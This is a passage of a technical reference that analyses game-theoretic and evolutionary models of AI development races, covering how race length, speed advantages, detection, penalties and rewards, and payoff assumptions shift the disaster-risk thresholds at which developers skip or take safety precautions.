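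An extension in the same paper supports the same conclusion. In it, a disaster at an unsafe developer also destroys a fraction γ of its rival's payoff, and the conditionally safe boundary in a very long race becomes the collective boundary divided by 2 − γ. The two boundaries coincide at γ = 1 because the formula then multiplies the conditionally safe developer's payoff by 1 − p_r. The original formula should have included this factor to account for that developer's own unsafe conduct.

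### Where speed still matters in a long race

Han and colleagues conclude that speed does not affect the zones in the late regime, where monitoring is the main factor. This is correct for the collective boundary, since two unsafe developers are equally fast and split the market evenly whatever the value of s. It is also correct when a conditionally safe developer meets an always unsafe one, because both move at the same speed from the second round on.

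It isn't correct when always safe meets always unsafe. These two developers travel at different speeds for the whole race, and the faster one takes s/(s + 1) of the market in every round. Without detection, the boundary in a very long race is

p_r > [4c(s + 1) + 2b(s − 1)] / [b(1 + 3s)].

With b = 4 and c = 1, this gives 0.64 at s = 1.5 and 0.80 at s = 3. At s = 1.5, a safe developer receives 1.6 of the market's 4 units and has 0.6 left after subtracting the safety cost c. At s = 3, it receives 1 unit and has nothing left. According to the paper's supplement, a larger s makes the conditions for safe play harder to meet.

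The table below returns to a detection probability of 0.1 and compares the two speed factors at each race length, using the published payoffs.

| Boundary | s | W = 100 | W = 10,000 | W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Collective | 3 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Always safe against always unsafe | 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
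| Conditionally safe against always unsafe | 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Conditionally safe against always unsafe | 3 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

Doubling the speed factor raises the always-safe boundary by 0.12 in the shortest race and by about 0.17 in the other two. The effect of speed on this pair therefore doesn't weaken as the prize gets further away, but its source shifts from winning the prize to holding more of the market.

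Han and colleagues base their statement on simulations that include all three strategies, in which the conditional strategy hides the effect. A calculation with 100 developers, a selection strength of 0.1, a disaster risk of 0.6 and W = 1,000,000 gives these shares of time in which the population is always unsafe.

| Strategies in the population | s = 1.5 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe and always unsafe | 29% | 95% |
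| All three, published payoffs | 2% | 5% |
| All three, with the conditional strategy's own disaster risk | 16% | 40% |

In the middle row, speed has almost no effect. Unsafe developers can invade an always safe population more easily at s = 3, but conditionally safe newcomers soon displace them. Once the conditional strategy carries its own risk, it displaces unsafe developers much more slowly, and speed matters again. So the claim that speed stops mattering in long races depends on having conditional developers whose payoff protects them from disaster.

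### When safe play spreads although unsafe play would pay more

In a short race, the dilemma is that unsafe play spreads although developers would earn more if they were all safe. In a long race, the population can instead stay mostly safe when unsafe play would earn everyone more. With p_fo = 0.1, W = 1,000,000 and a disaster risk of 0.4, each developer earns about 1.19 per round in an all-unsafe population and about 1.0 in an all-safe one, yet under the published payoffs the population is unsafe only 13 percent of the time. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should promote risk-taking in the late dilemma zone.

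Conditional play and detection can each produce this reversal. Conditional play does so when detection is low, because its boundary is then half the collective one, and safe play spreads at risks where unsafe play would give the group a higher payoff. With s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.1, this range of risks first appears at about 9,300 rounds, which agrees with the paper's remark that risk-taking should be promoted beyond roughly 10,000 steps. But the range exists only because of the missing disaster risk. When that risk is included, the conditionally safe boundary never falls below the collective one at this level of detection, so the reversal disappears.

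Detection produces a reversal that does not depend on the conditional strategy, because it discourages individuals from being unsafe much more than it reduces the group's income. An unsafe developer loses a share p_fo of its market income to a safe rival. Two unsafe developers lose market income as a pair only when customers catch both, which happens in a share p_fo² of rounds. At a detection probability of 0.3, a lone unsafe developer therefore loses 30 percent of its market income, while an unsafe population loses only 9 percent.

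| Detection probability p_fo | Collective boundary | Always safe against always unsafe | Conditionally safe against always unsafe, published payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | below 0 | 0.17 |

These are the limits for an infinitely long race at s = 1.5. The always safe boundary drops below the collective one at a detection probability of about 0.18. From about 0.49 it is negative, so always safe is risk-dominant over always unsafe even if disasters never happen. At a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 0.2, an unsafe population earns 1.2 per round and a safe one earns 1, but a safe newcomer is more than 20 times as likely to take over an unsafe population as an unsafe newcomer is to take over a safe one. Above a detection probability of 0.71, an unsafe population earns less than a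 safe one at any disaster risk, so selection no longer favours the population that earns less.

In one variant, a developer that customers catch acting unsafely also loses its market income for many rounds afterwards. This doesn't change the outcome of short races, which the prize still decides. In a long race, if the loss lasts for a substantial part of the race, the outcome is the same as if customers caught every unsafe move.

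Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise welfare in the late dilemma zone, while at high disaster risks an intermediate level is best. By welfare they again mean the developers' average payoff. If a disaster harms outsiders h times as much as the developers' success is worth, counting that harm, as in the short race, divides the collective boundary by 1 + h. At h = 1 and p_fo = 0.1 the boundary falls to 0.25, which is also the published conditionally safe boundary, so that form of the reversal vanishes even without correcting the payoff. At h = 10 and p_fo = 0.5, unsafe play would be better for everyone only at disaster risks below 3 percent. The argument for less monitoring therefore applies to products whose failures harm hardly anyone except the company that made them.

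More developers make the conflict worse in both short and long races. In a short race at s = 1.5, unsafe play spreads at risks up to 0.94 with five developers, up from 0.78 with two. In a long race with N developers, the published conditionally safe boundary is the collective boundary divided by N. If the market is worth 6 per round, safety costs 1 and unsafe play is never detected, the collective boundary is 0.33 for two developers and 0.83 for five, while the conditionally safe boundary is 0.17 for both. The collective boundary is high for five because each safe developer earns only 0.2 after paying for safety, so the group would gain a lot by skipping it. This result also relies on the assumption that conditionally safe developers face no risk when they skip safety.

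### Sorting real races into short and long ones

The same disaster risk can call for opposite policies, depending on how long the race lasts. At a risk of 0.4, with s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.1, developers are better off all safe if the race lasts fewer than about 2,700 rounds, and better off all unsafe if it lasts longer. Near 2,700 rounds the exact timing matters a good deal, although Han and colleagues say it is not crucial as long as one knows whether it is early or late. No regulator can observe W, B or b directly.

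Han and colleagues want regulators to first estimate how long different AI races are likely to last. In his 2023 summary, Han suggested that an AI that can do everything humans do would probably take very long to build, while self-driving cars safer than the average driver would not. These are forecasts, and if a regulator treats general AI as a long race and relaxes its monitoring, but the finish turns out to be near or the prize enormous, it will have encouraged unsafe play where developers are already most inclined to it.

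Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conduct has no effect on W in their model, although scandals might delay a technology for everyone, and lost public trust could do so even without deliberate misconduct. A simple calculation illustrates the possible effect in a short race. If unsafe play by everyone makes the race k times as long, the collective boundary changes from 1 − 1/s to 1 − k/s. At s = 1.5, a delay of 20 percent lowers the boundary from 0.33 to 0.20, and a delay of 50 percent removes the innovation zone because it cancels the extra speed.

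The other limit is that the model treats the development of a whole technology as one race. General AI would require solving several subproblems, which different teams may solve on different time-scales, so a long effort could contain short races. If one stage takes 100 rounds and brings a prize of 1,000, the prize is worth 10 per round, more than the market income of 4, even when the final goal is a million rounds away. Developers might skip safety precautions in that stage and take them in others. None of the three basic strategies allows this, because none depends on the stage of the race.

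### Models in which the end is uncertain or the developers set the pace

In Han's summary, a race that continues to another round with constant probability ω lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. W is 100 when ω = 0.99 and one million when ω = 0.999999. The end of the race is uncertain, but developers learn nothing as it goes on, and the payoffs depend only on the average length. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* takes W as given.

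Fernández Domingos and Han used a similar ending in their experiment. Each race could end after the fifth round, and after every later round, with probability 0.2, so the expected length was nine rounds. Conditional strategies play a much larger role in their evolutionary model of this game than in the baseline model's short races. Under strong selection, the always unsafe strategy dominates when the maximum disaster risk is 0.1, and the conditionally safe strategy dominates when it is 0.9. At 0.6, the most common strategy is the conditional one that starts with UNSAFE.

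The rules of the game suggest why opening with UNSAFE works well. Against a rival that is always safe, a developer that opens this way skips safety once, leads by half a step until the end and wins. Each player carries the risk of only its own unsafe rounds, so in a nine-round race this developer bears a ninth of the maximum risk, or about 7 percent, compared with 60 percent for one that is always unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and keeps the same ending rule. In both versions, the players' choices do not affect the chance that the race stops.

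Developers control the timing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a classical game theory model without imitation. It examines a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the current level of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends all profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as that gap grows.

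This model has no finish line and therefore no W. Firms gain from being ahead at every moment, and they can slow the whole race by holding back. The analysis focuses on strategies that depend only on the current situation, not on how the firms got there. Among these strategies, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop. In the baseline, a more distant prize weakens the incentive to race, but here a firm has a reason to race as long as its profit depends on its lead.

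## When some developers are faster for reasons other than skipping safety

In the races considered so far, a developer could move faster only by skipping safety. A developer with a high enough base speed v can take every precaution and still win, so an unequal race might be safer than an equal one. This depends mostly on how v compares with the speed factor s.

### The missing evolutionary model

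A non-exhaustive search of arXiv and the web found no published evolutionary model of an AI race in which some developers are permanently faster than others at equal safety. The closest models found leave out this difference. Han and colleagues introduce their 2020 baseline with developers that differ in speed, but add that higher speed may only be achievable by cutting corners, and in the model itself developers go faster only by playing UNSAFE. The network models vary only the number of rivals each developer has. Every company has the same two possible speeds in Fernández Domingos and Han's model and in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

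Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe a 2020 model by Naudé and Dimitri as an evolutionary model of a race within one country, in which public procurement and taxes on development can encourage cooperation. They mention no lasting difference in speed between developers.

The mathematics is not the obstacle. In the baseline, all developers face the same payoff table, so one population is enough. If fast and slow developers have different payoffs, each group needs a population and a replicator equation of its own, a standard extension that *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for studying games, sets out. With x for the share of leaders that are always safe and y for the share of laggards that are, the equations are

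dx/dt = x (1 − x) (leaders' payoff from SAFE − leaders' payoff from UNSAFE)

dy/dt = y (1 − y) (laggards' payoff from SAFE − laggards' payoff from UNSAFE).

The two equations are coupled because the leaders' payoffs depend on y and the laggards' on x. Developers copy only others in their own group, so a slow developer can't mistake the results of a faster rival's computing power for the results of that rival's strategy.

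### Unequal capability in models without imitation

Models outside evolutionary game theory often include unequal developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams.

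If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up can let the leader win, which is worth 1 − e times the leader's safety level, or cut its own precautions until it wins, which is worth its own safety level. It stops cutting when the two are equal, so its safety level is 1 − e times the leader's. The leader only needs to stay just ahead, so its safety level exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. Together, these conditions give the leader a safety level of Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If the enmity is 1, the leader's level falls to 0.3 and the runner-up takes no precautions.

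This is a reason to expect unequal races to be safer, since a leader can use its lead to take precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities increases the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. In the last case, teams that see they have similar capabilities cut their precautions.

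The team with the highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this certainty with a probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

e^(m k₁) / (e^(m k₁) + e^(m k₂)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in k wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6, and more than 99 percent at m = 50. Higher decisiveness makes the race more dangerous in most cases, because sacrificing a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. A wider known gap still makes both states safer. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, above roughly m = 6 in the main example. In a less decisive race, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm of discovering a small one.

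They illustrate this with four historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind the Soviet Union and revived a delayed US satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. States that know they are far behind the nuclear powers mostly accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

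Four cases, each chosen to fill one cell of a two-by-two table, can show how the mechanism might work but can't test it. The missile case also fits loosely because it shows a rapid build-up rather than carelessness in development, but it suggests that a state's belief about its position can matter more than its actual position.

Both models treat the race as a single decision. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let knowledge grow over time, so a laggard may catch up. They found that a wider gap does not always reduce the danger. A laggard gives up on risky shortcuts if it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. The laggard most willing to cut corners is hostile to the leader and fairly close behind it. They compare it to a runner who is a little too far back to win honestly.

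Several models from 2026 also have leaders and laggards, but they do not all define them the same way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, the frontrunner has a given capability advantage, and a country that races while its rival pauses gets a separate boost. Racing lowers the safety level from 1, a full moratorium, to 0.85. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

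In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, both firms have the same top speed, so the leader is just whichever firm is currently ahead. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. This pattern of a careful leader and a careless follower also appears when the leader's advantage is permanent.

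### A leader and a laggard with the baseline payoffs

The following example is this reference's own calculation. The leader has a base speed of v and the laggard has a base speed of 1. Playing UNSAFE multiplies a developer's speed by s. The other settings come from the baseline: s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, B = 10,000, W = 100, and no detection. Each developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE for the whole race. The faster one wins the prize, and the two share the market in proportion to their speeds. As in the baseline, an unsafe developer loses everything it has earned if it has a disaster, but its rival is not hurt.

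Suppose first that the leader is twice as fast as the laggard, so v = 2. With SAFE, the leader moves 2 steps per round and the laggard moves 1. With UNSAFE, the leader moves 3 and the laggard moves 1.5. The leader wins whatever either side does. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| v = 2 | laggard SAFE | laggard UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| leader SAFE | 201.7 and 0.3 | 201.3 and 1.7 × (1 − p_r) |
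| leader UNSAFE | 303 × (1 − p_r) and 0 | 302.7 × (1 − p_r) and 1.3 × (1 − p_r) |

The leader's best reply hardly depends on the laggard. Playing SAFE is better for the leader once the disaster risk p_r exceeds about 0.33. This is the baseline's lower boundary, 1 − 1/s, and v drops out of it because it multiplies the leader's speed whether the leader plays SAFE or UNSAFE. A leader that no one can catch only weighs finishing sooner against losing everything in a disaster, so it avoids the dilemma that equally fast developers face at risks between 0.33 and 0.78.

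The laggard cannot win the prize, so it earns only its share of the market. Against a SAFE leader, it receives 1.33 of the 4 units if it plays SAFE and keeps 0.33 after paying for safety. If it plays UNSAFE, it receives 1.71 and pays nothing for safety, but it may lose this income in a disaster. It therefore plays UNSAFE until the risk reaches about 0.81. If the leader is UNSAFE, a SAFE laggard earns nothing, so the laggard prefers UNSAFE at any risk below 1.

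With v = 2, both developers are UNSAFE at risks below 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.81 the leader is SAFE and the laggard is UNSAFE, and above 0.81 both are SAFE. In 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts guessed that strong teams would invest in safety and weak teams would cut it. That guess holds here over a wide range of risks, but the laggard's motive is different from the one they had in mind. Skipping safety will not let the laggard catch up, but it does so because it can't afford safety.

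The model's result here also differs from that of Stafford and colleagues, whose distant laggard gives up on risky technology. Their laggard gains nothing from deploying it without a chance of winning, whereas this one earns market income in every round. The problem worsens as the leader's advantage grows. At v = 3 a SAFE laggard's market share just covers the safety cost, and beyond that SAFE play loses money.

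Because the laggard's decision depends on such small payoffs, small interventions can change it. At a disaster risk of 0.6, it would switch to SAFE if customers detected unsafe play a little more than half the time, or if a subsidy covered 0.36 of its safety cost of 1. Detection matters here, unlike in a short race between equals.

### When the leader's advantage is too small

If the leader is only 20 percent faster (v = 1.2), it moves 1.2 steps with SAFE and 1.8 with UNSAFE. A SAFE leader now loses to an UNSAFE laggard, which moves 1.5 steps.

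| v = 1.2 | laggard SAFE | laggard UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| leader SAFE | 121.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 152.2 × (1 − p_r) |
| leader UNSAFE | 182.6 × (1 − p_r) and 0.4 | 182.2 × (1 − p_r) and 1.8 × (1 − p_r) |

At a risk of 0.6, the laggard prefers UNSAFE whatever the leader does. It earns 60.9 instead of 0.82 if the leader is SAFE, and 0.73 instead of 0.43 if the leader is UNSAFE. The leader prefers SAFE against a SAFE laggard, but against an UNSAFE one it earns 72.9 with UNSAFE and 0.8 with SAFE. Both therefore end up UNSAFE. Each would earn more if both were SAFE, with the leader getting 121.2 instead of 72.9 and the laggard 0.82 instead of 0.73.

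At a risk of 0.8, the best replies form a cycle. If both developers are SAFE, the laggard switches to UNSAFE to win the prize, and the leader then has to switch too. Once the leader is UNSAFE, the laggard has lost its chance of the prize and faces a high risk for very little income, so it returns to SAFE. The leader no longer needs to take risks, so it also returns to SAFE. No pair of fixed choices is stable when the risk is between about 0.76 and 0.99.

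Under the two replicator equations, the populations go around this circle endlessly, but they don't spend equal time at each stage. Three of the four switches bring gains of 30 units or more per round, so they spread quickly through copying. The fourth, the laggard's return to SAFE, brings only 0.06, so it spreads slowly. With 100 developers on each side, a selection strength of 0.1 and rare mutations, both populations are UNSAFE about 96 percent of the time.

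| Disaster risk | Equal speeds | v = 1.2 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE |
| 0.6 | both UNSAFE | both UNSAFE | leader SAFE, laggard UNSAFE |
| 0.8 | both SAFE | cycle, mostly both UNSAFE | leader SAFE, laggard UNSAFE |
| 0.9 | both SAFE | cycle, mostly both UNSAFE | both SAFE |

The column for equal speeds shows the strategy that selection favours in the baseline. At risks of 0.8 and 0.9, a small permanent advantage is worse for safety than none. Two equally fast developers that both play SAFE split the prize, and each earns 51 per round. At a risk of 0.8, a developer that defects wins the whole prize, but its expected payoff is only about 30 after allowing for the risk, so neither has a reason to defect. A slightly slower developer wins none of the prize by staying SAFE, so it earns 0.8 that way and about 30 by defecting.

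### A leader that retaliates

A conditionally safe leader can make up the ground it loses in the first round, which a conditionally safe developer in a race between equals cannot do. With v = 1.2, the leader is 0.3 steps behind an unsafe laggard after one round, then gains 0.3 steps in every later round and wins easily. By the same algebra, a leader in a race of 100 steps needs to be only about 0.5 percent faster to make up for a SAFE opening.

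If the laggard plays UNSAFE, the conditional leader copies it and still wins, so the laggard only weighs market income against risk. It prefers SAFE once the disaster risk exceeds about 0.55. If leaders can choose among all three basic strategies and laggards between always safe and always unsafe, both sides play SAFE about 56 percent of the time at a risk of 0.6 and about 88 percent at 0.8. These figures include the conditional leader's own disaster risk, which the published payoff leaves out.

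The arrangement can still break down. While the laggards are SAFE, an always-safe leader earns as much as a conditionally safe one, so leaders may drift by chance into unconditional safety. Unsafe laggards can then win until the leaders retaliate again. Retaliation also requires the leader to notice quickly that its rival has skipped safety.

### How far the example can be trusted

The sharp difference between v = 1.2 and v = 2 comes from the baseline's rule that the faster developer always wins, which makes the race "perfectly decisive" in the terms used by Emery-Xu and colleagues. If luck played a part, a safe leader with v = 1.2 would sometimes beat an unsafe laggard, and one with v = 2 would sometimes lose. The outcome would then change gradually as v passes s, and a safe leader could never be certain of winning.

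The example also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. With v = 2 and a risk of 0.6, the winner is careful, but the laggard suffers a disaster in six races out of ten. If that disaster harmed other people, a careful leader would not be enough to make the race safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version of their model in which the eventual loser's precautions also affect the overall risk, as they would if both states tested the technology. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on the risk grows, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

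Finally, v may not be permanent. RAND, a policy research organisation, has modelled competition between two economies over artificial general intelligence to work out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The model tracks gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, which can reinforce one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back AI development. In this model, a lead gives the leader time, because a follower that breaks the agreement must first close the gap. A follower that relies little on knowledge spreading from the leader closes it faster.

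If v drifts down from 2 towards 1.2 during a race, the leader can ignore its rival at first but not later. A leader that sees this coming might start cutting corners before it has to. The always safe and always unsafe strategies don't allow for such a change of plan.

The evidence therefore suggests that one strong leader is safer than several similar ones, but it doesn't settle the question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. *Racing to the Precipice* and the v = 2 example also favour a clear leader. But none of these models covers what a developer does with its lead once no one can catch up, which may matter more to everyone else than how carefully it won.

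### Penalties and rewards that change speed

A developer's speed can also depend on how others respond to its conduct. Han and colleagues modelled this in a paper on positive and negative incentives (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). All developers in the model have the same base speed. The paper covers both punishment of unsafe rivals and rewards, in which a safe developer speeds up another safe one, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

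When a developer punishes or rewards a rival, the rival's speed changes by s_β and the developer's own speed falls by s_α. (The subscripts are unrelated to the selection strength β.) After a rival plays UNSAFE, a punisher lowers the rival's speed from s to s − s_β, and the punisher's own speed drops from 1 to 1 − s_α. A rewarding developer always plays SAFE, and it raises a SAFE rival's speed to 1 + s_β while losing s_α itself. These changes take effect in the next round and do not accumulate.

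Suppose that punishment costs both sides the same amount, so s_α = s_β. The punisher remains slower than its unsafe rival and still loses the race. But the race lasts longer, so the prize is worth less per round. At s = 1.5, an unsafe developer normally finishes in 67 rounds and earns 150 per round from the prize. If both sides lose 1 unit of speed, it needs 198 rounds and earns about 50. A formula for the number of rounds, r, gives the risk above which punishers are risk-dominant over always unsafe developers:

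p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With no punishment, this is the upper boundary of 0.78. It falls to 0.72 if each side loses half a unit of speed, to 0.60 if each loses 1, and to 0.33 in the extreme case where neither side finishes. In ordinary social dilemmas, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. Here it works even when it slows both sides equally, because delay hurts whoever was going to win.

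Rewards work less well. Two rewarding developers move at 1 + s_β − s_α, and they are risk-dominant over unsafe ones if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

Helping other developers improves on plain safe play only if the help benefits the recipient more than it sets back the giver. Developers who reward others with help are also vulnerable in a way that punishers aren't. An always safe developer accepts their help, gives none in return and reaches the prize first, so that strategy soon replaces theirs. Rewarders are rare in the long run, but they matter because they can displace unsafe developers and then give way to always safe ones.

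Han and colleagues compared rewards and punishment at a disaster risk of 0.75, just inside the dilemma zone, with s_α = s_β = 1 and a weak selection strength of 0.01. Developers who were always unsafe made up 34 percent of the long-run population with punishment and 90 percent with rewards. A calculation from the published payoffs gives about 95 percent with neither. Rewards did better only when they were costly to give but very effective. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the unsafe share was 16 percent with rewards and 26 percent with punishment. At a selection strength of 0.1, these shares became 0 and 72 percent, so rewards still did better, but the size of the difference depended heavily on how closely developers follow payoffs.

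When both punishers and rewarders were present, the results resembled those with punishers alone. Punishers accept rewards without giving any, so they replace rewarders.

### The over-regulation finding

Punishment can suppress unsafe play in the innovation zone if it slows the punisher so little, and the target so much, that the punisher becomes the faster of the two. This happens when the target's loss of speed, s_β, exceeds the punisher's, s_α, by more than s − 1. With s = 1.5, s_α = 0.25 and s_β = 1, the punisher moves at 0.75 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins the prize. Han and colleagues call the result over-regulation.

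Rewards don't cause overregulation. Always safe developers replace the rewarders, and unsafe developers then replace the always safe ones, so development in the innovation zone stays unsafe. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that rewards are the more prudent choice while the risk of a technology is unknown. They recommend strong penalties if regulators can establish early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

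With the same payoffs and a disaster risk of 0.25, each developer earns about 58 per round if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe, so over-regulation lowers developers' income by around 12 percent. If outside harm h is included, as it was for the baseline, this loss disappears at the same risk once a disaster harms others by more than a third of what a success is worth.

The model also lets only safe developers slow their rivals, and only in response to unsafe conduct. Han and colleagues mention that real developers may interfere with competitors for worse reasons, for example through cyber-attacks. A system that rewards reports of misconduct would have to distinguish responses to unsafe conduct from this kind of interference.

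### Incentives in an unequal race

The searches found no published model that combines penalties and base speed, but the leader-and-laggard example can show how they might interact. The figures are again this reference's own calculations.

Suppose a regulator cuts 0.4 from the speed of any developer that plays UNSAFE, without affecting the other developer. With v = 1.2, an UNSAFE laggard moves at 1.1 and can no longer beat a SAFE leader. The leader prefers SAFE once the disaster risk exceeds about 0.15, and the laggard prefers it above about 0.57. At a risk of 0.6, both play SAFE, whereas without the penalty both would play UNSAFE. The same penalty would fail at that risk with two equally fast developers, because UNSAFE play at 1.1 would still beat SAFE play at 1, and the risk would have to exceed about 0.70 before safe play spread. A small permanent advantage makes an unregulated race more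 dangerous, but it also lowers the penalty needed to make the race safe, because the penalty only has to bring an unsafe laggard below the leader's safe speed.

Helping the laggard can also keep both developers safe. Suppose a public programme raises a SAFE laggard's speed from 1 to 1.2, so that it ties with a SAFE leader and they split the prize. At a risk of 0.8, each then earns 61 by playing SAFE, while switching to UNSAFE would earn the laggard 30 and the leader 36, so both stay SAFE. The leader gives up half the prize but still does better than in the unsafe race that would otherwise occur most of the time. At a risk of 0.6, the leader would prefer to skip safety and win alone, so the help would not be enough.

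*The IAEA Solution*, a draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a similar bargain between states. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both states prefer it to a race. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two states.

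## How the results depend on the payoffs assumed

The dilemma zone depends on several assumptions in the payoff table. Han and colleagues model a race between two developers, judge each by its average payoff per round, and give the whole prize to the faster one. They also assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that skipped safety, and that a developer that customers catch skipping safety loses one round of income. Each assumption can be changed independently.

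Changing the assumed payoffs moves the collective boundary and the risk-dominance boundary, which are 0.33 and 0.78 at baseline in a short race with s = 1.5. The figures below use the baseline settings with a detection probability of 0.1. Figures without a cited source were calculated for this reference from the published payoffs.

### Whole-race totals instead of averages per round

The baseline uses the average payoff per round, which rewards a developer for finishing early. This measure suits a company that starts the next race as soon as it has finished the last, but it suits a single race for a dominant technology less well, because the winner has nothing comparable to do with the rounds it saved.

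If the payoffs are totals for the whole race, the speed factor drops out of the prize terms.

| Total from the prize, developer in the row | against always safe | against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| always safe | B/2 | 0 |
| always unsafe | (1 − p_r) B | (1 − p_r) B/2 |

Two safe developers now earn more than two unsafe ones at any disaster risk above zero. Always safe is risk-dominant if B/2 > (1 − p_r) × 3B/2, which gives

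p_r > 2/3.

With the market income included, the boundary is 0.66, and it is the same for every s because any lead wins the whole prize. The baseline's 0.78 at s = 1.5 therefore consists of 0.67 from winning and only 0.11 from collecting the prize sooner.

The choice of payoff measure can reverse a prediction. At s = 3 and a disaster risk of 0.7, the baseline puts the race in the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads. If total payoffs are used instead, those of always safe add up to 0.5B and those of always unsafe to 0.45B, so safe play has the advantage.

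Most real developers probably fall between the two measures, since they prefer to be paid sooner but don't value a prize 1.5 times as much just because it came 1.5 times as fast. If finishing early makes the prize worth g times as much, the collective boundary is 1 − 1/g and the risk-dominance boundary is 1 − 1/(3g). The next table uses a discount rate of 10 percent a year to set g.

| Length of a race between safe developers | s | g | Collective boundary | Risk-dominance boundary |
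|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.22 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 years | 3 | 1.95 | 0.49 | 0.83 |

Changing the payoffs moves the collective boundary a great deal and the risk-dominance boundary much less. In a three-year race, most of the baseline's innovation zone becomes dilemma zone. The claim that unsafe play spreads at moderate risks therefore depends much less on the assumed payoffs than the claim that developers are sometimes better off for it.

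Totals also have a flaw in long races, where market income matters more than the prize. They leave out income after the race ends, so an unsafe pair that finishes early loses a third of its sales at s = 1.5, although customers would presumably go on buying. With totals, the collective boundary in a race of a million rounds falls from 0.49 to 0.24, and at s = 3 an unsafe population never does better than a safe one. Both results come from leaving out that later income, so averages per round are the safer choice for long races.

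Fernández Domingos and Han use expected totals in their evolutionary model, where going faster doesn't shorten the race. With their payoffs, two always safe players expect 59 each. Before the risk of a setback is counted, two always unsafe players expect 68 each, and an always unsafe player expects 121.6 against an always safe one, who gets 5.4. If each of two tied players faces its own risk, the collective boundary is 0.13 and the risk-dominance boundary is 0.66. The experiment's three risk levels, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, fall below, between and above these boundaries.

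### Splitting the prize

The 2/3 in the last calculation comes from winner-takes-all. Suppose instead that an unsafe developer gets a share q of the prize against a safe rival, which gets the rest. In totals, always safe is risk-dominant if

½ + (1 − q) > (1 − p_r)(q + ½), or p_r > (2q − 1)/(q + ½).

If the developers split the prize in proportion to their speeds, as they already split the market, q is s/(s + 1) and the boundary becomes

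p_r > 2(s − 1)/(3s + 1).

| Speed factor s | Baseline | Totals, winner takes all | Totals, split by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

At s = 1.5 the boundary falls to 0.18, less than a quarter of its baseline value, and at s = 1.01 it is close to zero instead of 0.67. Speed matters again because a bigger lead now brings a bigger share.

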